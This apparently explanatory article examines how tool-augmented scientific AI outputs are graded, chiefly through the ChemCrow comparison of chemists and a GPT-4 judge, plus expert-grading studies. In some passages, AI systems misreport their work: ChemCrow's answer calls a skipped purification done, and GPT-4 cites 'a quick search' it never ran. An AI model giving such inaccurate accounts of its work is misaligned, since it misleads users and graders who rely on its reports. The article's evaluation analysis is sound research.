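# Grading tool-augmented scientific outputs: domain experts, language-model judges and ground-truth checks

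## What is graded, by whom and against what

A tool-augmented output is an answer that a language model produces with the help of external software, databases or laboratory equipment. For example, a model planning a chemical synthesis may look up the molecule in a database, send it to a route-planning program, fetch prices from suppliers and write up the results. An unaided answer is one that a model produces without tools. In both cases, a person or a program must judge whether the answer is right, and people use the resulting scores to compare systems.

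Deciding how to grade an answer is easy when the question has one correct option, but working scientists rarely ask such questions. *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) drew 178 opening messages from the live traffic of a commercial research agent. Seven in ten had files attached, many did not fully state the goal, and there was usually no validated answer to compare the output with.

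### One request, from prompt to answer

ChemCrow, the chemistry agent that Bran, Cox and colleagues (2024) describe in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, is a convenient example because its developers published their logs. It connects GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, to 18 tools, most of them for chemistry. The model writes a "Thought" about the state of the task, then an "Action" (the name of a tool) and an "Action Input" (the tool's input). Text generation pauses while an ordinary program runs the tool and adds the result to the text as an "Observation". The model uses the result to write its next thought, and the loop repeats until it produces a final answer.

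Many of the tools take molecules in SMILES, a notation for writing a molecular structure as a line of text. Letters stand for atoms, and chemists leave out most hydrogen atoms, so ethanol is CCO. An equals sign marks a double bond, and parentheses enclose a branch. Lower-case letters mark atoms in aromatic rings, and a matching pair of digits shows where a ring closes, so benzene is c1ccccc1.

One of the logs in ur-whitelab's *ChemCrow-runs* concerns atorvastatin, the cholesterol drug sold as Lipitor. The user wanted a synthesis, the cost of the reactants, and a verdict on whether making the drug is really cheaper than buying it. If ChemCrow could not find the prices, it was to try another route. The run went like this:

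1. A lookup tool converted the name "atorvastatin" into a SMILES string of about 80 characters.
2. A route planner found 15 routes and returned one, nominally for 500 mg of product: take 0.7 millimoles of a tert-butyl ester (atorvastatin with a protecting group still attached), add the solvent dichloromethane and some trifluoroacetic acid, stir for an hour, concentrate, purify.
3. A price tool found the ester at $9 for 250 mg.
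4. For the solvent, ChemCrow submitted the string CCl2, and the tool rejected it. (In SMILES a digit marks a ring closure, not a number of atoms; dichloromethane is ClCCl.) A web search then turned up a price of $44.
5. For the acid, the web search found nothing. ChemCrow asked the user, who typed back "i don't know, ignore it".
6. The price tool found atorvastatin itself at $6 for 1 mg.
7. ChemCrow concluded that buying the drug is likely cheaper than making it.

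The prices do not support that conclusion. The 0.7 millimoles of ester weigh about 430 mg, so two packs at $9 are enough, and with the solvent the total is $62, plus the cost of some acid. The same number of molecules of finished atorvastatin, at $6 a milligram, would cost over $2,300. Buying may still be sound advice for reasons ChemCrow did not give: the $6 price is for a 1 mg catalogue quantity, generic atorvastatin is cheap in bulk, and a chemist's time costs money.

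### Text, result and tool record

A grader of this run could look at the final text, the computed result, or the tool record, which is the log of a run's tool calls, inputs, outputs, code and files. The verdict depends a good deal on which of these the grader looks at.

The final text is clear and specific. It also contains both prices, so a careful reader can catch the bad comparison without any access to the log. (GPT-4, which the researchers had also set up as a grader, listed the comparison among the answer's strengths.)

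The computed result here is the route with its quantities. Arithmetic can check some of it. A mole of atorvastatin weighs about 559 grams, so 0.7 millimoles of ester can give at most 391 mg of the drug, not 500 mg. Checking whether the stated amount of acid is enough takes a chemist or an experiment. A chemist might also question whether this counts as a synthesis, since the starting material differs from atorvastatin by only one protecting group. That depends on what the user needed, so calculation can't settle it.

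ChemCrow never found a price for the acid and never tried a second route, which only the tool record shows. This is perhaps forgivable, since the user had dismissed the problem. But the final text doesn't mention it, so a grader who sees only that text will assume the costing is complete.

Any of these three objects can be right while another is wrong. In the preprint of *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, Bran, Cox and colleagues (2023) ran ChemCrow five times on one question about the products of two hydrogenation reactions. The tools returned the correct products every time, but in two runs the model misread one product, a ring with an ordinary alkane side chain, as a trans-alkene and gave a wrong explanation of the mechanism based on that error. A grader who checked only the predicted molecules would have passed all five runs.

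The reverse also happens. In another of the logs that ur-whitelab published, ChemCrow had a laboratory robot make the insect repellent DEET. The robot could not do the purification step, so the software deleted it from the instructions. ChemCrow's final answer still describes the mixture as "concentrated, and purified". Someone reading that answer could not tell that the step was skipped, and a test for the presence of DEET might not reveal it either.

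The tool record also includes files, which are often the main thing users want from newer agents. Brueckner and colleagues gave their graders read-only access to each run's output folder and found that 47.9% of 1,602 runs had left no files there. Not every request needs a file, but an answer that describes an analysis reads much the same whether or not the analysis exists.

### Graders and forms of grading

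There are three kinds of grader. A domain expert is a person trained in the field of the task, such as a synthetic chemist who grades a synthesis plan. A model judge is a language model prompted to grade another system's output. An automatic check is a program that compares the result with something known or computable. For example, it might recalculate a yield, run submitted code against tests, or compare a number with the true value in a simulation.

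A ground-truth check tests a result by computation, known answer or experiment, without relying on a grader's opinion. Automatic checks are the most common kind, and experiments are slower. To confirm that the robot had made DEET, Bran and colleagues analyzed a sample with a mass spectrometer. They expected a signal at 192 and found one at 192.14.

The ChemCrow study used all three kinds of grading. Four chemists graded the answers, GPT-4 graded them in the role of a teacher marking students, and instruments tested the compounds made in the laboratory. The chemists preferred the tool-augmented outputs, but GPT-4 gave higher grades to the unaided answers. This disagreement is the best-known example in the field's argument over grading.

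The grading method can be chosen separately from the grader. In a pairwise preference, the grader sees two outputs and picks the better one. This is quick, and people find it easier than assigning numbers, but the preferred output may still be wrong. With an overall score, the grader rates each output on a scale, say from 1 to 10, and must decide how to weigh a wrong reagent against a clear explanation, so two graders can give the same score for unrelated reasons.

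With a rubric, the grader no longer makes that decision. A rubric is a written list of criteria, often with points, and the grader judges each criterion separately. One criterion for the atorvastatin request might be "gives a price for every reactant", and another "the cost comparison follows from the prices". The points add up to a score, and an output can be counted as a success if its share of the points is above a pass threshold. Rubrics vary widely in how specific they are. Brueckner and colleagues applied the same eight broad dimensions to every request, because they could not know the requests in advance. HealthBench, a test of health advice, has 48,562 criteria that 262 physicians wrote for 5,000 individual conversations.

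The remaining form is comparison with a reference answer prepared in advance. If the answer is a number or a multiple-choice letter, a program can compare the two, and this is a ground-truth check provided the reference is right. If the answer is a synthesis route, a person or a model has to decide whether a different route is a mistake or an equally good alternative, so the grade again depends on opinion.

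Benchmarks in science use nearly all of these. In the comparison by Brueckner and colleagues, the exam-style suites use answer keys, while agent benchmarks such as ScienceAgentBench and BixBench belong to a group that uses reference outputs, tests and rubrics. In SciGym and GeneBench-Pro, the agent studies a simulated biological system whose structure the benchmark's designers already know, so the ground truth is exact but the system is artificial. K-Bench uses real requests and has no answer key, so its three model judges do all the scoring.

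### Why tools make grading harder

Tools may well make a model's output more accurate, since a database lookup is more reliable than the model's memory, but they also make the output harder to check by reading.

Part of the trouble is that small differences in notation matter. The SMILES strings for atorvastatin and for the ester in the plan above are identical except for eight characters at the end, which encode the entire change the reaction makes. In an unaided answer that ur-whitelab logged, GPT-4 wrote 2-bromo-2-methylpropane as C(C)(C)Br instead of CC(C)(C)Br. Without the first C, the string describes 2-bromopropane, a real compound with one fewer carbon atom. Software rejected CCl2 because that string describes no molecule, but a program that tests only for valid strings will accept C(C)(C)Br. To catch the error, the grader has to convert the name independently and compare the two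 strings.

The supplement to *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (2024) describes how the researchers redrew the names and strings in the answers as structural diagrams before four chemists graded them. Some of GPT-4's unaided answers were hard to redraw. The names did not always match the reactions in the surrounding text, and some passages could be read in several ways, so whoever prepared the grading sheet had to guess the right reading before the experts saw the answers.

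Specialisation also makes these outputs hard to grade. A single tool-augmented output may combine a predicted reaction, a supplier's price and a safety classification, and few people have the expertise to judge all three. A plausible value also doesn't show where it came from, so a price from a supplier's database looks the same as one the model made up. A correct call to a poor prediction tool produces an error that can't be found in the model's reasoning. Bran and colleagues point out that bad tool outputs can lead an agent to wrong conclusions, and that bad inputs make any tool useless. To tell whether the tool or its input was at fault, a grader needs to see more than the answer.

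### Measuring agreement

Researchers usually test a grader by comparing its verdicts with those of another grader, most often a model judge's with a domain expert's. The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of outputs on which the two give the same verdict, but it makes graders look better than they are when most outputs pass.

Suppose two graders each pass 90% of outputs but do so at random, with no regard to quality. They will both pass an output 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. They agree on 82% of outputs by chance alone. Cohen's kappa, a statistic that Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

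kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means the agreement expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. If the two graders in the example agree on 90% of outputs, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Out of 100 outputs, they both pass 85, both fail 5, and disagree on 10. Each grader therefore passes half of the 10 outputs that the other fails. A grader who passes everything without reading it would also agree 90% of the time with a colleague who passes 90%, but their kappa would be 0.

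Kappa depends on the pass rate as well as on raw agreement. If both graders passed only half of the outputs, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 90% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.80. Kappas from studies with very different pass rates are therefore hard to compare, so it helps to have the raw agreement and the pass rates too.

Graders who give scores instead of verdicts can agree on a ranking but disagree about how good the work is. In K-Bench, for example, the model judges ranked the nine systems in broadly the same order, but Brueckner and colleagues found that zero, one or two systems reached the threshold for acceptable work, depending on the judge.

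Agreement between graders does not show that they are accurate, because they may make the same mistakes. To measure a grader's accuracy, one must test it on outputs already known to be correct or wrong, then calculate its sensitivity (the share of correct outputs it passes) and its false-pass rate (the share of wrong outputs it passes).

### Three positions

One view is that domain experts must do the grading, because only someone trained in the field can reliably tell a correct result from one that is merely plausible. Another is that model judges can do it if experts write the rubric, since checking an output against explicit criteria takes less knowledge than producing the output or grading it from scratch. A third is that results should be checked against ground truth wherever possible, with human or model opinion used only for the rest.

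Hardly anyone holds one of these to the exclusion of the others, and many benchmarks mix them. The disagreements are over narrower questions:

- Can a model grade work that it could not have done itself?
- Do model judges reward fluent, complete-looking answers over correct ones, and does a rubric cure them of it?
- Must a grader see the tool record, or is the final answer enough?
- How often do experts agree with one another, and what does their time cost?
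- How far do a grader's mistakes move the measured capability, the score a system receives as distinct from what it can do?

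## The ChemCrow comparison of chemists and GPT-4 as graders

Most of these questions arise from the disagreement between human graders and GPT-4 in the ChemCrow study. Bran and colleagues published two easily confused versions of the comparison, which differ in their tasks, human graders and GPT-4 verdicts.

### The first preprint, April 2023

The first preprint covers 12 use cases, such as planning a synthesis, predicting the product of a reaction, or finding a safer molecule similar to a toxic one. GPT-4 answered each one without tools, and ChemCrow answered each one with tools. The researchers who built ChemCrow then graded both sets of answers.

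GPT-4's average score was about 4.5 points below ChemCrow's for correctness of the chemistry (4.79 against 9.25) and less than 3 points below for task completion (6.87 against 9.62). The researchers evidently found GPT-4's answers fairly complete but often wrong, and a grader who can't check the chemistry could easily overrate such answers.

The model judge, a separate instance of GPT-4, gave the two systems about equal scores. The researchers told it to act as a teacher grading two students. It had to list each one's strengths and weaknesses, give a grade from 1 to 10, and explain why the grade was not perfect. They told it to consider only "the quality and clarity of the thought process" and "whether the solution addresses the full given problem", and did not ask it to judge whether the chemistry was right.

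In one task, the user wanted to make paracetamol (acetaminophen) and to know where to buy the ingredients and for how much. ChemCrow proposed reacting 4-aminophenol with acetic anhydride, a standard route. GPT-4 proposed reacting phenol with acetic anhydride, which cannot work because paracetamol contains a nitrogen atom and neither ingredient has one. The judge gave GPT-4 a 9 and ChemCrow an 8. It credited GPT-4 for approximate prices and safety warnings, and marked ChemCrow down for finding no price for acetic anhydride. It treated GPT-4's failure to mention 4-aminophenol as a missing detail.

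The instructions partly justify the judge's 8, because the researchers had asked about completeness and ChemCrow's answer was incomplete. It is harder to see how a route to the wrong compound "addresses the full given problem".

The judge sometimes scored ChemCrow higher. When the user asked for a new, non-toxic relative of the antibiotic trovafloxacin, the judge gave ChemCrow a 9 and GPT-4 a 7. GPT-4 had written that it could not search databases or confirm that its molecule was new, and the judge marked it down for not completing the whole task.

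### The published version, 2024

In the version published in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, the comparison had 14 tasks, which the researchers had developed with expert chemists and sorted into synthesis, molecular design and chemical logic. The panel of four chemists now did the human grading. For each task, they chose the answer they were more satisfied with and scored both answers on correctness of the chemistry, quality of reasoning and degree of completion.

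Bran and colleagues also tried to hide which system had written each answer. They shuffled the order in which the chemists saw the two answers. ChemCrow's usual chain of thoughts and actions would have identified it, so they added a final step that summarized its output in the style of an ordinary assistant. They also replaced chemical names and SMILES strings with drawn structures, as described above.

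The chemists scored ChemCrow higher on all three dimensions, and its advantage was clearest on the more complex tasks. The GPT-4 judge, which had earlier rated the two systems equal, now rated GPT-4 higher on average.

The chemists preferred GPT-4 on some easy, well-known syntheses, including those of DEET and paracetamol. The researchers think GPT-4 gave more complete answers on these because it had memorized them from its training data, which would mean that the experts rewarded completeness too. A robot was able to carry out a ChemCrow plan for DEET, so a preference for GPT-4 on that task doesn't necessarily mean that ChemCrow's chemistry was wrong.

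Bran and colleagues vary in how strongly they state their conclusion about model judges. In the abstract of the October 2023 revision, they write that GPT-4 cannot tell clearly wrong GPT-4 answers from ChemCrow's. In the discussion they go further, claiming that the judge prefers GPT-4's answers, lacks the knowledge to assess them, and is unusable for benchmarking wherever facts matter. In the conclusion they say only that GPT-4 evaluation may be less reliable than human evaluation, which is much easier to defend.

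### Takemoto's catalyst

The researchers give a detailed expert analysis of one synthesis, that of Takemoto's organocatalyst, a molecule that helps chemists make one mirror-image form of a product in preference to the other. The molecule has a thiourea group at its center, a carbon atom double-bonded to sulfur with a nitrogen atom on each side. One nitrogen is attached to a benzene ring and the other to a cyclohexane ring, which also carries a dimethylamino group (a nitrogen with two methyl groups).

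There is a direct way to make a thiourea. An isothiocyanate, a molecule with an N=C=S group, reacts with an amine that has a hydrogen on its nitrogen, and the thiourea forms in one step. ChemCrow's answer does this. It mixes the benzene-ring isothiocyanate with the cyclohexane diamine in a common solvent, stirs for 24 hours at 25 °C, concentrates and purifies. The expert analysis calls this a standard procedure and credits the answer with giving quantities, conditions and reaction times. (When the researchers ran the reaction on a robot, the product had the expected mass.)

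GPT-4's plan has six steps:

1. Start with a cyclohexane ring that carries a dimethylamino group and an alcohol group, and protect the alcohol.
2. Convert "the amine group" to an isothiocyanate.
3. Separately, take a benzene ring with an amine group and protect the amine.
4. Convert that to a thiourea with carbon disulfide.
5. Join the two pieces.
6. Remove both protecting groups.

This looks like a real synthesis plan, and the reagents it names are real. Bran and colleagues list these faults:

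- The chemical names are inaccurate, and software could not parse them. (The name for the protected alcohol in step 1 describes a ring that contains silicon and oxygen, not a cyclohexane ring.)
- The described reactions need interpretation before anyone could try them.
- The protection steps are unnecessary.
- The route could scramble the three-dimensional arrangement of the starting material.
- The route does not lead to the target.

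The last fault is fatal, and tracking the atoms is enough to see it. The only amine in the step 1 molecule is the dimethylamino group, which the finished catalyst needs intact. Step 2 would use up that group if the reaction worked. Step 6 then uncovers an alcohol group, although the catalyst contains no oxygen.

The judge gave ChemCrow 7 and GPT-4 9, partly because GPT-4's plan included protection steps, which the expert analysis counts as a fault. In the log that ur-whitelab published, the judge praises the plan for "addressing stereochemistry and protecting group strategies" and writes that the answer shows "a deep understanding of organic synthesis". Its only criticism is that the answer could have covered purification, side reactions and other possible difficulties in more detail.

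The judge marked ChemCrow down for leaving out details of purification and for ignoring the stereochemistry (the three-dimensional arrangement) of the starting material. The second complaint is correct. ChemCrow's recipe calls for the "trans" diamine, which specifies only that the two nitrogen groups sit on opposite faces of the ring. The trans diamine has two mirror-image forms, and the user had asked for a catalyst made from one of them. A chemist who bought a mixture of both would get a mixture of mirror-image catalysts instead of the single form the user wanted. The published expert comments on ChemCrow's answer don't mention this problem, and weighing the product can't reveal it because mirror images have the same mass. GPT-4's answer specified the right mirror-image form but named the wrong compound.

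The judge therefore found a real gap in the good answer, and failed to notice that the bad answer would not produce the catalyst.

### The judge's comments on other tasks

The files from ur-whitelab also contain the judge's comments on other tasks. In these seven runs, which include the Takemoto task, it graded GPT-4 higher:

| Task | ChemCrow | GPT-4 | Main complaint about ChemCrow's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
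| Propose a catalyst for converting carbon dioxide | 7 | 9 | No reason why the molecule would work |
| Add hydrogen bromide to an alkene, with and without a peroxide | 8 | 9 | No systematic names for the products |
| Compare two hydrogenation catalysts | 9 | 10 | "Minor inaccuracies" in the SMILES strings |
| Find and make a relative of paracetamol | 7 | 9 | No price check |
| Plan a synthesis of Ricci's catalyst | 7 | 9 | No protecting groups or control of stereochemistry |
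| Find the boiling point of a reaction product | 7 | 9 | Assumed a single product |
| Plan a synthesis of Takemoto's catalyst | 7 | 9 | Stereochemistry and purification |

Five of the seven pairs of grades are 7 and 9, though the answers vary widely in quality. The comments are more informative than the grades.

The judge sometimes had good reasons to prefer GPT-4's answer, and many chemists would probably agree with it on the carbon dioxide task. ChemCrow took phenol, had a tool modify it more or less arbitrarily, found no patent on the result and called it a novel catalyst. GPT-4 proposed a type of molecule that is known to activate carbon dioxide and explained how it might work, though it never gave an exact structure.

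In the boiling-point task, the user asked about "the" product of isoamyl acetate and ethanol. ChemCrow reported isoamyl alcohol at 130 °C. GPT-4 pointed out that the reaction needs a catalyst and gives two products, ethyl acetate and isoamyl alcohol. The judge rightly called this the better answer. But in a nearly identical task in the first preprint, GPT-4 named ethyl isovalerate instead of ethyl acetate. That is wrong, because the acetate group from the starting material has to be in one of the products. The judge still praised GPT-4 for correctly identifying the product. Both times, it seems to have rewarded the discussion that sounded more knowledgeable, whether or not it was correct.

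The judge's error is easier to identify on the hydrogen bromide task. The bromine can attach to either carbon of a double bond, and the peroxide changes which one. ChemCrow gave both products correctly as SMILES strings. GPT-4 stated the rule correctly but misnamed both products. Read literally, its name for the first describes the product of the peroxide reaction, and its name for the second puts the bromine on a carbon that was never part of the double bond. The judge praised GPT-4 for giving systematic names and marked ChemCrow down for omitting them.

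On the hydrogenation task, the judge criticized ChemCrow's SMILES strings, which are correct. There is a mistake in both answers, but it is a different one: they call the first product a cis-alkene, and a double bond at the end of a chain has no cis and trans forms. The judge overlooked this in both cases and gave GPT-4 full marks. (The researchers' own discussion of the task doesn't object to "cis-alkene" either.)

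Ricci's catalyst is closely related to Takemoto's. GPT-4's synthesis used the same central reaction as ChemCrow's, with extra steps to protect an alcohol group and remove the protection at the end. The judge called protecting groups crucial. Judging by the product's mass, the researchers made the compound without them.

### What the judge read

The judge read different material in the two versions, and this may help to explain why its verdict changed.

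In the first version, the GPT-4 judge evidently read ChemCrow's whole log. On the boiling-point question, it praised the "student", ChemCrow, for looking up the compound's registry number after the first web search failed. That step appears only in the log, and ChemCrow's final answer was a single sentence giving the temperature.

For the later version, the run files contain the log, then ChemCrow's final answer, then a rewritten summary headed "ChemCrow output". The program passes ChemCrow's result to the judge along with the task and GPT-4's answer. The code in these files doesn't make clear which text that result contains, but the judge's comments do:

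- On the hydrogen bromide task, the judge mentions that the student used a tool called RXNPredict. ChemCrow's final answer doesn't name this tool, but the summary does.
- On the paracetamol task, the judge complains that the student did not check the price of the molecule. The log contains the price check, so the judge can't have read the log.

Only the summary fits both comments. In the paracetamol case, the price tool had replied that the compound was not purchasable. The summary keeps that conclusion but not the lookup behind it. GPT-4, meanwhile, had written that "a quick search" put its own suggestion below $200. It had no search tool. The judge credited it with checking the price. (GPT-4 also gave its molecule a second name, 4-acetamidophenol, which is just another name for paracetamol.)

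The first preprint has a similar paracetamol task, with a limit of $500 instead of $200. In that task, the judge could read in the log how ChemCrow found a price of $657 per gram and then planned a synthesis. The judge gave ChemCrow 9 and GPT-4 7, but in the later version it gave ChemCrow 7 and GPT-4 9. Both systems proposed different molecules the second time, so this is not a clean experiment, but the change is suggestive.

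The summary step was meant to stop the chemists from recognizing ChemCrow, but it may also have put ChemCrow at a disadvantage with the judge. The researchers asked the judge to grade the thought process after the summary had removed most of ChemCrow's. Only a seven-step recipe and a line about safety remained from the Takemoto run. GPT-4's answer explained what each step was for, so a judge looking for reasoning would find more of it there, whether or not the reasoning was good.

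### Other explanations for the disagreement

The chemists and the judge also had different instructions. Only the chemists scored correctness as a separate dimension. Bran and colleagues describe the judge's task as deciding whether the thought process is "correct", but the prompt in the first preprint uses the words "quality and clarity" instead. The later run files don't include the prompt. The judge's replies in those files have a new layout but still focus on the thought process and on whether the student addressed the full problem.

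This surely accounts for some of the disagreement, but probably not all of it. The chemists also favored ChemCrow on reasoning and completion, the dimensions closest to the judge's instructions, although their scores for these may have depended on correctness, since a route to the wrong compound doesn't complete the task. The judge also commented on accuracy unprompted, calling GPT-4's answers "accurate" on both the hydrogen bromide and hydrogenation tasks, so its grading did not simply leave correctness aside.

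ChemCrow runs on GPT-4, so GPT-4 wrote most of the text on both sides of the comparison that it graded. Self-preference is a model judge's tendency to score its own or its family's outputs higher than other graders do. It may have affected GPT-4's grades here, but only by favoring text that GPT-4 wrote from memory over text that it wrote from tool results. A study with only one model judge can't test this.

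The drawings gave the chemists a considerable advantage. Someone looking at a diagram of GPT-4's Takemoto route can see the alcohol group that shouldn't be there. The GPT-4 judge had to work this out from long systematic names, several of them malformed. But the drawings were partly someone's interpretation of GPT-4's route, so the chemists and the judge were not grading quite the same answer.

The chemists saw the answers in random order, but in the runs above ChemCrow's answer always came first, as "Student 1". If the judge had any tendency to favor the second answer, GPT-4's answer would have benefited every time.

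The chemists were also imperfectly blinded. Several of the summaries still mention tools by name, and some of GPT-4's answers open with "As an expert chemist", the role the researchers had assigned it. If the chemists' grading sheet contained these texts unchanged, a chemist could have learned to tell the systems apart after a few tasks. Asking the chemists to guess which system wrote each answer would have been a useful check.

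Finally, the comparison is small, with only 14 tasks and two systems, and the researchers acknowledge that their choice of tasks may have introduced bias. They designed the tasks to test the use of chemistry tools, which favors the system that has them. The choice of tasks matters more for the claim that ChemCrow is better than for the claim about graders, but different tasks could also have changed how often the graders disagreed.

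GPT-4's Takemoto route and its nitrogen-free recipe for paracetamol are still wrong. With these instructions and these texts, GPT-4 graded wrong chemistry above workable chemistry, in cases where anyone with the right knowledge can check the error. We can't tell from the study how much of that came from a lack of knowledge and how much from the way the researchers set up the judging.

### A design that would separate the causes

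GPT-4 is a 2023 model, so its grades are weak evidence of how well current models judge chemistry. But the same confounds could affect a comparison with any judge, and a better design is not complicated.

The main requirement is to give both kinds of grader the same rubric and the same materials. For the Takemoto task, the criteria might include:

- The final step produces the requested compound.
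- The starting material has the requested stereochemistry.
- The plan gives amounts and conditions for each reaction.

ChemCrow's answer meets the first criterion, fails the second, and meets the third except for the details of purification. GPT-4's answer fails the first and the third, since it gives no amounts. A judge that worked through this list could still be wrong, but readers could see which criteria it judged differently from the chemists.

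With this as the baseline, researchers could change one thing at a time:

| Possible cause | Change | Result that would point to it |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | Go back to the original "teacher" prompt | The judge moves away from the chemists again |
| Drawn structures | Give the plain text to a second group of chemists and to the judge | Both miss errors that they caught with structures |
| Self-preference | Add judges from other developers | Only GPT-4 favors the unaided answers |
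| Order | Grade each pair twice, with the order swapped | The higher grade follows the position |
| Missing log | Add the tool record for both kinds of grader | ChemCrow's grades change |

The model's share of this takes little work, but the chemists' share takes a lot, because nobody can grade the same answer twice without being influenced by the first grading. Each change in what the chemists see therefore needs a new group. Two groups of four chemists, with each chemist grading two answers to each of 14 tasks, already means 224 gradings.

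Planting errors would also help. For example, an evaluator could replace 4-aminophenol with phenol in a correct paracetamol recipe and leave the rest of the text unchanged. Because the correct verdict is known in advance, such tests would give a false-pass rate for both the chemists and GPT-4. They would also keep style from affecting the grades, since the right and wrong answers would have almost the same wording.

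## The case for grading by domain experts

Planted errors test a grader only on mistakes that someone has already thought of. Advocates of expert grading worry more about mistakes nobody anticipated. They believe an expert notices these, knows which are fatal, and can tell whether a correct result was worth having. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a guide to automated research, ranks expert evaluation as the most credible way to judge novelty, significance and correctness, but also describes it as slow, expensive and noisy.

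### Errors that nobody listed

Some of the clearest examples come from health advice. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists compared pairs of answers to 25 requests in their own field. OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one answer in each pair, and its GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the other. The experts picked the better answer and explained why.

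One dietitian rejected an answer because "carbohydrates alone do not increase the risk necessarily". Another thought it far more important to warn a person with diabetes about the dangers of the ketogenic diet. A psychologist called an answer harmful for "taking a couple nonspecific symptoms and telling someone what they likely have", because patients then arrive with a fixed and possibly wrong idea of themselves. Another psychologist preferred a short list of symptoms because too much information could needlessly worry a reader who might have obsessive-compulsive disorder.

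Someone writing grading criteria would find that last objection very hard to anticipate. They would probably check whether the answer covers the main symptoms, and might well give extra points for listing more. GPT-4, the model judge in this study, made roughly that mistake. It tended to equate clarity with detail, repeated points from the answers as reasons for its choices, and did not flag inaccuracies that the experts considered serious.

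A rubric could include any of these points, but somebody would have to think of them beforehand, which is difficult. A criterion broad enough to cover surprises, such as "contains nothing harmful to the client", requires the grader to have something like the expert's knowledge to recognize harm. A narrow criterion is easier to apply but covers only what its writer foresaw.

Domain experts can also help write the lists of errors that graders use. The 20 error patterns in *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) came from a close reading of 68 questions and answers, in collaboration with domain experts. When ten more scientists tried the list, it helped them detect problems they had overlooked. Experts evidently miss things too, so it makes sense to give them a list and let them report errors that aren't on it.

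Szymanski and colleagues also counted how often the graders chose the same answer:

| Graders compared | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and experts | 68% | 64% |
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 and lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4 told to act as an expert, and lay people | 76% | 76% |

If every grader chose each model's answers equally often, chance agreement would be 50%. Kappa would then be 0.28 and 0.20 between GPT-4 and the experts, compared with 0.50 and 0.44 among the experts. The expert persona raised agreement by four percentage points, or one request in 25.

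GPT-4 agreed with lay people more often than the experts agreed with one another. Szymanski and colleagues suggest that this is because developers tune their models mostly on lay people's preferences. If so, such a judge would grade specialist work somewhat like a well-read member of the public.

The researchers also asked about particular qualities of the answers. On accuracy, GPT-4 agreed with the experts 56% of the time in dietetics and 80% in mental health. Each field had only 50 such questions, spread over five categories, so each percentage rests on about ten comparisons and the large gap between the fields may not be reliable. The judge is also a 2023 model, and the answers were unaided. This early result is more useful for the experts' reasons than for its percentages.

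### Which errors matter

Graders must judge how much errors matter as well as find them, since nearly all research has some. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence on how experts and models weigh errors. In its "shadow evaluation", an AI agent gets the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public. The researchers who wrote that paper then grade the agent's attempt as they would a conference submission. They have spent months on the question, and the agent can't look up their findings.

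The researchers used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them, and the other was about detecting when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data that doesn't fit its assumptions. The agent was Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, running in a general-purpose framework called OpenClaw. For each question it had six days, $3,000 of model usage, rented processors and web access.

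These results were computed, unlike the health advice. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and supplied code to reproduce their numbers. Kirgis and colleagues went through the logs and found no evidence that the agents had hidden or misrepresented results to tell a better story. A ground-truth check that reran the code would probably have passed most of the work.

The human authors rejected both papers, giving the personas paper 2 out of 6 ("Reject") and the other 1 ("Strong Reject"). David Africa of the UK AI Security Institute, an author of the original personas paper, called the experiments and methods "bizarre, and hard to understand". Viet Nguyen of the University of Toronto, who graded the other paper, objected mainly to its logic. The agent had found that a few signals from inside the model didn't work and concluded that none would, which Nguyen called "a huge leap".

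The experts also liked some of the work. They thought the literature reviews were impressive and that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas. They were also interested in a minor finding in the personas paper, whose value takes some knowledge of the field to recognize. Training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it misbehave much more widely, but the agent found that training only on the style of such answers did not have this effect.

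The agents could also call on a simulated reviewer, a separate instance that saw only the finished PDF and a NeurIPS review form. Its final reviews contained many of the experts' criticisms:

| Fault | Human author | Simulated reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of traits to study (personas) | "appear hand-picked" | "the friendliest possible case" |
| Measurement (personas) | "weak and potentially circular" | Asked how a fixed word list can measure verbosity rather than topic |
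| Conclusion too broad (tables) | A "proof by example" fallacy | Six hand-designed statistics can't establish that there is no advantage |
| Little that is new (tables) | Named two earlier papers that cover the same ground | "largely confirms an existing prior" |

The simulated reviewer never recommended acceptance over fifteen rounds of revision, but its usual verdict, "Weak Reject", was milder than either human verdict. It also presented the fatal criticisms alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated all the criticisms as about equally important. The agents added caveats and narrowed their claims, but they needed to start again with better data. Kirgis and colleagues think harsher, better-calibrated reviews might have made the agents change course.

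This is good evidence that a model can find a serious fault without treating it as serious, but weaker evidence about whether models can tell good research from bad. Both papers were poor, so the test could not show whether a reviewer would recognize a good one, and a reviewer that rejected everything would have done just as well. Another model-based tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, so the result also depends on the model reviewer used.

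The experts' verdicts also have weaknesses. They cover only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and would have found it hard not to compare the agent's approach with their own. Some graders also coauthored the evaluation. The faults they describe are specific enough for other specialists to check, but a grader who decides what counts as success after reading the work has a lot of freedom.

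*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) removes much of that freedom by fixing the standard in advance. Ten scientists, nearly all from US national laboratories, proposed follow-ups to their own computational papers and said what a successful one must achieve. A model drafted rubrics from their answers, the scientists made 112 edits, and a model judge applied the rubrics to 135 papers written by AI agents. None of the papers met all the conditions. This design uses the experts' standard but doesn't require anyone with their knowledge to read the finished papers, so errors the experts didn't think to list may go unnoticed.

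### Whether a result is worth having

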